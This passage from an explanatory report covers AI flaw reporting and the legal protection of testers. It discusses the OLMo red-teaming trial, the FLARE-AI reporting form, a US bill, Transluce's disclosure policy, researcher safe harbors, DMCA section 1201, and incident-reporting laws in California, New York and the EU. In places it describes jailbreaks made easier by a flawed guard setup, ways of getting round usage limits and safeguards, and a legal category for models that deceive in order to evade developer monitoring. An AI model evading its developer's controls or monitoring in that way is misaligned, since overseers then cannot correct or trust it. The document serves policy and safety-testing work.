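The judges also found a mistake in their own setup. OLMo worked with a second model, WildGuard, which was supposed to block harmful requests and answers. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo did not always follow the instruction, which made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see this setting. Many of their reports therefore concerned how the organisers had connected the two models. A commercial deployer could make the same mistake, so a card that describes only the underlying model would not be enough.

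Some problems came from haste, as the organisers planned the event in three months and combined four separate pieces of software. Participants had no way to mark individual answers as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgments in a free text box. Spot checks showed that several reports contained claims that their own data contradicted.

The software's log is worth copying because it recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit twenty bad answers and hide two thousand good ones. If a developer offered outside testers a similar log, a pharmacist among them could prove that three wrong doses came from 100 consecutive conversations.

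### Changing the promise instead of the model

Another participant, a policy researcher, reported that OLMo's model card could be read as supporting use for legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues write that this substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two known incidents in which lawyers cited invented cases in court filings. They do not measure the effect, and it depends on lawyers reading the card. The model still gave legal advice as readily as before. If a company handled the dosing error this way, it would add "not for medical use" to a document that hardly any parent reads, and the chatbot would keep giving wrong doses.

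Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose would come into scope even if the developer never intended it. The panel could then recommend a temporary safeguard, or decide that the public should know about the flaw even though it lies outside the card. Parents' questions about medicine would be a good candidate. However, the clause leaves the threshold open, as "X% of users", and normally only the company knows how many users ask about medicine.

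The trial's organisers also learned that judging reports takes specialist knowledge. They had legal experts nearby and used reference tools to check whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues advise companies that cannot judge reports about a particular use of their model to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. A refusal protects parents better than a line in a model card, but it deprives them of the model's correct answers. Hiring a pharmacist to read the reports would avoid that loss, and a large developer could easily afford one.

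### Three proposals from 2025

The OLMo trial involved one developer and one model. In 2025, 34 authors proposed a system for the whole industry with three parts: a standard report, a disclosure programme at each company and a centre that forwards reports. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal.

The standard report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to handle first. The form fills in some fields automatically.

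Each company's programme would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. It would publish rules for testing and offer safe harbor to researchers who follow them. People could report a flaw anonymously and still discuss it with the company while engineers reproduce and fix it. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes such discussion difficult.

The third part, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, developers, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it. CERT/CC already does much of this for vulnerabilities, so the centre would be new mainly because it would also take reports of bad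 behaviour.

The case for a centre depends on how often flaws transfer. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), flaws can transfer between systems with similar training data or a similar design, but none of these proposals gives a figure for how many do. If most flaws transfer, a report to a single company leaves most of the affected users exposed, but a centre that alerts everyone will mostly create work for engineers who then find nothing wrong if few do.

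In April 2025 the researchers were discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners and planning a prototype website for standard reports, which came out before any pilot.

### Twelve systems, from 7 fields to 53

Before building the FLARE-AI website, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The table shows six of the twelve, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

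| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| ATLAS, run by the research organisation MITRE | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
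| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The survey included four forms run by AI developers. Three were for reporting vulnerabilities, and the fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, was for safety incidents. None was meant for a hazard such as the dosing error. A parent could have reported it to a public database instead, but the people who run the database can't change the chatbot.

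A form with more fields does not always collect more useful information. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but not for its exact version or the product through which the reporter used it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, which engineers need to know because it determines how quickly they must act.

Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that the forms existed. Several had found a flaw in more than one company's models and wanted to know where to send it. They often had to fill in a different form for each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A parent almost certainly wouldn't spend that long reporting a flaw, though a salaried security researcher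 might.

### One report for many recipients

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the design. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, coordinators, bounty platforms and policy organisations. None of the groups consisted of ordinary users, so it is uncertain whether a worried parent, for example, would find the design easy to use.

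FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, whether real or synthetic?

The answers determine which questions come next. A parent reporting the wrong dose would probably answer no to all three, so they would not have to describe an attacker or an injury. Only six fields are compulsory, but someone with more evidence can complete up to 30.

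If a person answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI does not accept the report and tells them which authorities to contact. In many places it is a crime to possess or send such material, even as evidence, so a person who attached an image to prove that a model could make it might be breaking the law. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database had guidance for these cases, although Google's programme refers people to a separate form for illegal content. The Grok case shows why the guidance matters, since many people who noticed the problem must have seen illegal images.

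At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems the person has named. The person can add or remove recipients, or download the report without sending it to anyone. Other organisations' software can read the file, so a developer could load it directly into its own list of problems.

Most of this delivery did not work when the site opened in July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the site produced a file and a list of places to send it. Reporters could write one report instead of a dozen, but they still had to send it to those organisations themselves.

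Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the FLARE-AI form leads people to report more flaws or helps companies fix them faster. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for some questions.

FLARE-AI's design limits it in two ways. It does not test other companies' models, so the two rivals with the same dosing error may never hear of a parent's report. It also can't change a recipient's rules, so a security team that rejects reports of wrong answers sent through its company's own form can also reject those sent through FLARE-AI.

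Easy delivery helps spammers too, because a single worthless report could take up engineers' time at a dozen organisations. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the delivery system if nobody controls access to it. Bugcrowd, which handled reports at the OLMo trial, uses reputation scores to filter out people with a poor record. But these scores require a lasting identity, which anonymous reporters don't have.

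### A national database with no duty to fix

A bill in the US Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), would create an official register of AI flaws. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June. The version that advanced is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026).

The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws. NIST would bring together companies, academics, non-profit groups and other agencies to agree on definitions, ways of ranking severity and norms for when to publish. It would also create a national database or adapt an existing one, and a university or research institute could maintain it.

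The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues, so the dosing error would qualify as one. An entry in a national database could also give the error a shared reference, like a CVE number.

But the bill would not require a developer to report a flaw, answer a report or fix anything. It offers no legal protection to people who report flaws. NIST would have to describe its progress to Congress within three years, but the bill sets no date for opening the database. For incidents, NIST would only ask interested groups to consider a voluntary process and assess whether it was worth the cost.

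A database that named companies and showed how long each flaw had gone unrepaired could put pressure on those companies, as publication does on software vendors. Whether this database would do so depends on rules that the bill leaves to NIST and the groups it consults, including the developers.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June to send the bill to the full House (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The next day, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House had gone home until after the November elections. The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its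 supporters will have to introduce it again.

That has happened to a similar bill. In September 2024 the same committee approved a bill directing NIST to update its vulnerability database and support voluntary reports of AI incidents. Representative Jay Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024), but the bill never became law. Unanimous support in committee does not mean the database will be created.

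### Sixty days for some flaws, no fixed period for others

Until Congress acts, organisations that test AI systems have to choose their own rules for publication. Transluce, a non-profit research group, issued its first policy in August 2026. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently.

Transluce calls something a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, an attacker could use it to do real harm soon, and a specific and feasible fix exists. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer because the developer is making an honest effort. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. CERT/CC allows 45 days, and Project Zero has usually allowed 90.

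The category includes universal jailbreaks, which fit the definition badly because many have no specific fix. Transluce seems to include them because they are dangerous, which is a sensible reason, but 60 days would not help a company prepare for a jailbreak it could not stop. Transluce makes an exception for details whose publication would mainly help attackers, so it could announce the jailbreak and keep the method private.

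Behavioural flaws cover most of what Transluce studies, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. For these, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers three matters:

- whether a specific fix exists, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem
- whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw during a period of advance notice
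- whether secrecy would protect the public, or publication would help people choose a safer product without helping attackers

The third consideration matters most for the dosing error, and it favours early publication. The first two are less clear, because the developer might be able to block dosing questions in one language within a day but might need months to correct the model. Under this policy, Transluce could reasonably tell the developer about the error on Monday and the public on Friday.

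The policy also gives companies a reason to treat testers well, because Transluce may withhold advance notice from a developer that offers no safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against researchers. It may also withhold some of its test prompts, even from the developer. If the company then blocks only the reported prompts and declares the flaw fixed, Transluce can run the others to check. A pharmacist with 50 dosing questions could do the same by sending 25 and saving the rest.

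Case-by-case judgment means a developer can't know in advance how long it will have. This approach works for one organisation with expert staff and a modest number of findings. A national database or coordination centre with thousands of reports would need a default period for each kind of flaw, with exceptions, and so would a first-time reporter. Transluce may also sign confidentiality agreements to get special access to a system, and it warns that these could prevent it from following its own policy.

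### The risks of collecting reports in one place

Both a coordination centre and a national database would collect descriptions of unfixed flaws. An attacker who broke into either one would find a list of methods that still work, sorted by product. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI does not keep copies of reports on its own servers. A national database could not do the same, because its purpose is to store reports.

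Sharing reports creates a risk even without a central store, as the PHP2Shell leak showed. If each organisation that receives a report has a 2% chance of leaking it before the flaw is fixed, and leaks are independent, then sharing it with 12 organisations creates about a 22% chance of a leak. For a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, it may be better to tell only the developers whose models are known to be affected. A leaked report about wrong doses would do little harm, so that report could go to everyone immediately.

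Large companies could also gain too much influence. Longpre and colleagues worry that big organisations will find it easier to connect their systems to a standard format, while small developers struggle to join. Control over definitions may matter more. All nine developer representatives that Longpre's team consulted came from established AI companies, and H.R. 9333 would invite industry to help write the criteria for its database. It would be a mistake to exclude the engineers who handle reports every day, because they know things that nobody else does. But a company would benefit from a rule that a report is valid only if the flaw appears in most attempts, which would exclude the dosing error. A centre that relied on developers for funding or voluntary cooperation would find it hard to refuse such a rule.

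No form can settle every argument over what counts as a flaw. At the OLMo trial, the judges found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and that some religious images are forbidden in one country and celebrated in another. Cattell and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose developer promises to show professions in their true demographic proportions. Under a strict reading, any deviation would violate that promise, so the panel would have to decide how much error to tolerate. Cattell and colleagues also doubt that a model can be perfectly neutral in politics, especially if one party's supporters more often break some other rule the developer has set.

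FLARE-AI accepts every kind of report, which avoids these disputes at the start but leaves each recipient to settle them. Three companies could receive the same report about children's medicine, and one might correct the dose, another might close the report as an ordinary hallucination, and the third might ask for another 500 conversations. A public database that recorded all three responses would at least let parents and regulators compare them.

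## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

A pharmacist may need hundreds of conversations with a chatbot to prove that it gets children's doses wrong, and collecting them may break the developer's rules. FLARE-AI can help her address the report to the right company. A researcher safe harbor is meant to stop that company from closing her account or suing her, which FLARE-AI can't do.

### What a tester risks

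The most immediate risk for testers is losing their accounts. AI companies' terms of service bind users to usage policies that list what they may not do with the systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out many kinds of undesirable answers, including lawful ones. Someone who asks a harmful question to see whether the model refuses may therefore break the rules, and the company can close the account without going to court.

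The developer could also sue the tester for breach of contract. It would normally have to prove a loss, and a thousand short conversations about medicine cost a large developer very little. But a letter threatening a lawsuit can be enough to stop a tester who has no lawyer.

The third risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The act criminalizes accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access, and it lets some victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Under that reading, a pharmacist who types questions into a chatbot from her own account is probably safe, though the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.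 Someone who tricks an AI agent into opening a stranger's files would face much greater legal risk.

The last risk comes from section 1201 of the DMCA, the copyright statute that also created notice and takedown. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Researchers worried that it might also cover bypassing a chatbot's filters, because copyright probably protects at least some of its software.

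### How much the risk deters people

Longpre, Kapoor and their 21 co-authors had tested AI systems themselves or worked on the law and policy around them. They found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Their source for the suspensions is an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, who had tested whether the image generator Midjourney copied existing films. Southen also co-wrote the safe harbor paper.

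Researchers who describe the wider effects of account suspensions draw on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They say researchers often use the same account for other projects, so a suspension can disrupt more than the test that caused it. Many wait to see what happens to others before acting themselves. Some try milder attacks than the ones they think matter most, or share a dangerous finding only with close contacts, which can delay a public warning.

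This is good evidence that experienced testers worry about suspension and that it sometimes happens. It doesn't show how often testers are suspended or how much research people have abandoned. A better count would be difficult because studies that people were too afraid to start leave no record.

Longpre and colleagues observe that independent testing is concentrated on Meta's open models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers without an account to lose. This fits their view that fear of suspension discourages testing, but open models are also easier to study in depth, which may be part of the reason. Parents, however, mostly use chatbots that a company runs on its own servers, which outsiders can test only with the company's permission.

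Some companies give selected researchers special access. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing employees at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes, while applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. Companies may have had too few staff to read the applications. But a company that chooses its own testers can also favour people likely to agree with it.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

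Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher follows the company's disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbor, would protect the researcher's account from suspension. They want both because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a research project by suspending the researcher's account.

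The second promise is harder to keep. Suppose a company's filters flag 10,000 accounts a month for questions about weapons, and 20 of them belong to researchers. The company can't safely reopen every account whose owner claims to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it could let trusted universities or non-profit groups decide in advance whose accounts to protect, or give researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

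Advance approval would suit the 20 researchers, because the company could leave their accounts alone and treat the other 9,980 as before. It would be less useful to a pharmacist in a small shop who has no university to vouch for her. She would need the appeal, which starts only after she has lost access. A company that wants reports from both kinds of people should offer advance approval and an appeal.

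AI companies have since authorised some testing through their bug bounties, but it is unclear whether these cover someone who tests how often a model gives wrong doses. Transluce's policy on advance notice gives companies one reason to offer a broader safe harbor.

### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201, which would remove one of the legal risks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from the section, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000, and in 2024 the Office recommended more than two dozen. Supporters of the new exemption feared that the existing one for good-faith security research would not protect someone who tested whether a model discriminated by race, since that is not clearly a security flaw.

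The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a dispute over Jonathan Weiss's petition for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The bounty platform HackerOne, an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council and others asked the Office to extend the permission to "trustworthiness" research, which would include other harmful outputs. A group of academics supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

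The opponents were an association of app developers, film and music trade groups, and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Some objected that the exemption would be too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into disc players, so an exemption for any device running AI might let people break the locks on films. Others thought it was too early to make rules for a new technology this way, while legislators were still working on AI.

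The opponents' best argument was that the supporters had not identified a digital lock that section 1201 protects. The opponents said contracts were blocking the research, and the Copyright Office had no power to excuse anyone from a contract.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, sided with the researchers in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). It supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but doubted that section 1201 covered several of the methods the researchers described. If the Copyright Office agreed that it did not, NTIA wanted the Office to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened research. As another fallback, NTIA suggested reading the security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research.

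### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the final rule in October 2024 left it out, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office called the research socially important and thought any otherwise infringing copying it involved would probably be fair use. But the researchers also had to prove that section 1201 was what prevented them from doing it.

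The Copyright Office decided that section 1201 was not the cause of the researchers' difficulties. A company that runs a model on its own servers could suspend an account, limit the number of questions or change the model during a test even if section 1201 did not exist. In support, the Office pointed to the safe harbor paper, which the researchers themselves had cited and which warns that legal protection alone does not prevent account suspensions.

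It then considered the methods that researchers said they used.

| Method | The Copyright Office's view |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using a valid account against the terms | Not circumvention, because the person still logs in with valid credentials |
| Breaking into the login system | Could be circumvention, but nothing suggested that good-faith researchers would do it |
| Waiting longer between questions after reaching a usage limit | Closer to obeying the limit than to evading it |
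| Changing the internet address from which questions come | Does not appear to be circumvention, on a thin record |
| Wording a prompt to get past a model's safeguards | The record did not show that this was circumvention |

The third method would be enough for the pharmacist. If the chatbot allows 40 conversations an hour, she can hold 1,000 in 25 hours using a program that pauses whenever it reaches the limit. OpenAI's instructions to software developers explained how to do this. With ten accounts, she could finish in two and a half hours. The Office would not regard that as circumvention either, but the company might well close all ten accounts. The Office added that it was not endorsing breaches of a company's terms.

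Safeguards were the hardest case. Some companies put a separate filter on the model's inputs or outputs, some add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and some train the model itself to refuse. A person who gets past any of these receives a different answer but may gain no further access to the copyrighted software. The Office also noted that nobody had settled whether copyright protects a generative model, or whether people who use one through a website access it in the legal sense.

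The Hacking Policy Council had asked for this kind of clarification, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the outcome as good news for testers, with some reservations. That seems right, because the refusal gave researchers much of what NTIA had requested as a fallback, and an exemption would not have made Midjourney restore anyone's account.

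But it gave them less certainty than an exemption would have. The Office based its views on a limited record, and a court could disagree. Companies also still try to use section 1201 against automated access. Google sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results and resells access to them, under the section. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to file it again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. SerpApi's case differs from a pharmacist's because it sells this access, but a cautious university lawyer might still want an explicit exemption because of the suit.

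### The next chance, in 2027

The Office invited researchers to return in the next cycle with better evidence that section 1201 was obstructing them. Petitions for that cycle were due on 24 August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and intends to recommend renewing all of those exemptions except the one for medical device repair. The security research exemption would therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

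*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, which it sorted into ten classes. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, describes six of the classes, on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six concerns testing an AI system's behaviour, and it is unclear whether any of the other four does. Supporters of the proposed classes have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

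Gayed also quotes the Office as confirming that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets academic researchers, within its limits, bypass access controls to compile training data for AI models. A university researcher who breaks a lock on e-books to train a model may therefore have clearer protection under section 1201 than one who jailbreaks a chatbot to test its safety. The difference is understandable, because an e-book lock plainly controls access to a copyrighted work and a chatbot's refusal may not.

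Even a successful petition would take a long time and win only a temporary exemption. NTIA warned that a process that grants exemptions only every three years has trouble keeping up with fast-moving technology. A researcher who discovered a new obstacle in September 2026 had already missed this cycle's deadline, and the next cycle's exemptions would not start until 2030.

### Prosecutors, companies and European legislators

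Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. This reduces the most frightening risk, criminal prosecution, but the department can change the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or companies.

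It also covers only security research, which includes making an email assistant leak messages but not a pharmacist's count of the wrong doses an AI system gives. Longpre and colleagues want a safe harbor that extends the department's definition to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. Prosecutors have little reason to pursue the pharmacist anyway, so the narrow definition probably matters most for people who test agents or collect dangerous answers.

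HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, to refrain from legal action and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also agrees to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. These commitments cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. With a shared text, companies don't have to draft their own and researchers can learn one set of rules, but it protects researchers only if the developer of the system they want to test has adopted it.

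Some European countries protect security researchers by law. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission. They must have no intent to cause harm, do no more than the test requires, promptly tell the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's agreement before publishing. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. These laws give stronger protection than a prosecutor's policy because a defendant can rely on them in court. But they too were written for security vulnerabilities, which do not include errors such as an AI system recommending the wrong dose of a drug.

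| Protection | Whom it restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | Lawsuits, account bans, state charges |
| Section 1201 exemption for security research | Anyone relying on section 1201's ban on circumvention | Contract claims, account bans, hacking laws |
| Safe harbors proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Companies that promise them | Prosecutors and other companies |
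| HackerOne's standard | Companies that adopt it | Prosecutors and systems that other companies control |
| Belgian law | Belgian prosecutors and courts | Account bans, foreign law, flaws that are not vulnerabilities |

Only the companies' voluntary promises protect testers against account suspension, which is the protection the pharmacist is most likely to need. A legislature could make this protection mandatory by forbidding companies to suspend people for good-faith tests.

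### Misuse, and people who never agreed

One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would call themselves researchers. A person who wants instructions for a weapon may type the same prompt as a researcher testing whether the model will provide them. In 2024, the app developers' association complained that supporters of an exemption had not defined the research they wanted to protect, and that complaint would be fair if a safe harbor had no limits.

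Supporters answer that a safe harbor would protect only testers who follow published rules, avoid harming anyone and use the results to improve safety. In several studies that the Copyright Office reviewed, researchers published their results carefully, shortening harmful answers or printing only a few examples. A safe harbor restricts how a company may punish a tester but doesn't require it to turn off its filters, so a criminal who claimed to be a researcher would still face the same refusals as everyone else.

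A criminal who stole a protected account could keep attacking the model without being suspended. A company could reduce this risk by limiting each account's protection to a stated subject. The pharmacist's account could then be safe from suspension while she asks about children's medicine, but not if someone used it to ask about nerve agents.

Another objection is that a company can waive only its own rights. HackerOne told the Copyright Office about cases in which an AI system's owner takes part in a bias bounty but the separate companies that run copies of the system do not. If a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a developer's model, the developer can permit tests of the model, but the chain has its own terms and can still close a tester's account. Patients whose records the assistant can read have not agreed to the tests.

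A developer could deal with part of this by requiring its business customers to accept good-faith testing as a condition of using the model. The usual rule in software security protects the patients well enough. Testers use their own accounts and invented data, and stop if they come across someone else's. The pharmacist can easily follow that rule, since all 1,000 of her questions can be about invented children. The rule is much harder to follow when testing whether an agent leaks real messages, so in that case the company would do better to provide a test system with fake users.

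## Incident reports that developers owe to authorities

A researcher safe harbor would let a pharmacist measure a chatbot's dosing errors without losing her account, but it would not bring those errors to the attention of any public authority. Several recent laws require AI developers to report to the authorities, but they cover incidents rather than flaws. California's law already applies, New York's will apply from January 2027, and the European Union has two reporting duties, one of which legislators have in effect postponed.

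### Four kinds of incident in California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), including later fine-tuning. According to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

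1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

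A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

The chatbot's wrong dose does not fit any of the four categories. Even if the error poisoned 60 children, the chatbot would not have helped with a weapon or evaded control, and a mistaken answer would hardly count as murder or assault.

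The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but don't face that penalty.

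Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California therefore learns about some dangers before they cause harm, although the companies write the assessments themselves.

### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

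According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators obtained this wording instead. The change could matter a great deal in a slow investigation. If a developer found strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirmed it on 12 April, its New York report would be due by 4 March, but it could argue that its California report was not due until 27 April.

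The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and are also exempt from public disclosure. Penalties for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the Act does not let injured people sue over a missed report.

DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls both state laws possible "prime targets" under an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

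### Two European duties on different timetables

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that forms part of a medical device. They must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, a national product safety regulator, in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to any of these:

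- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most will start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

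Article 55, which already applies, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets specific deadlines in days. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it calls for staged reports, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

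| | California | New York | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authority | AI Office |
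| Highest penalty | $1 million | $3 million | Set by member states within the Act's limits | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | In effect from December 2027 | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

European authorities must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information in the reports confidential.

The European definition is much broader than the American ones, because harm to one person is enough. If a child became seriously ill after a wrong dose from the chatbot, the developer of the underlying model would have to tell the AI Office, provided Article 55 covered the model. The code sets a deadline of 15 days, or 10 if the child died. The developer would not have to report wrong doses that parents or pharmacists noticed in time.

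### What the public can report

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports from the public. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and the public can file confidentially. A report must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of its model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

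The pharmacist could not honestly give such a reason. Even when an incident qualifies, outsiders may have no way of knowing about it, as when a model deceives its developer. Under SB 53, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and it does not have to reply or pass a report on to the developer. New York copied this arrangement.

It is too early to know whether the portal works. California's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Both will contain anonymised totals for the incidents that officials have reviewed, so public reports that officials leave unread may not be counted. CalMatters (2025) notes that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

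Both states also require frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a model, which may be more useful to the pharmacist. This would fill a gap that Piao and colleagues found at many AI companies, though the developer does not have to answer. Under SB 53, employees who work on the risk of critical incidents at a large developer can report a danger anonymously within the company, which must send them monthly updates on its investigation. A legislature could give outside reporters the same updates.

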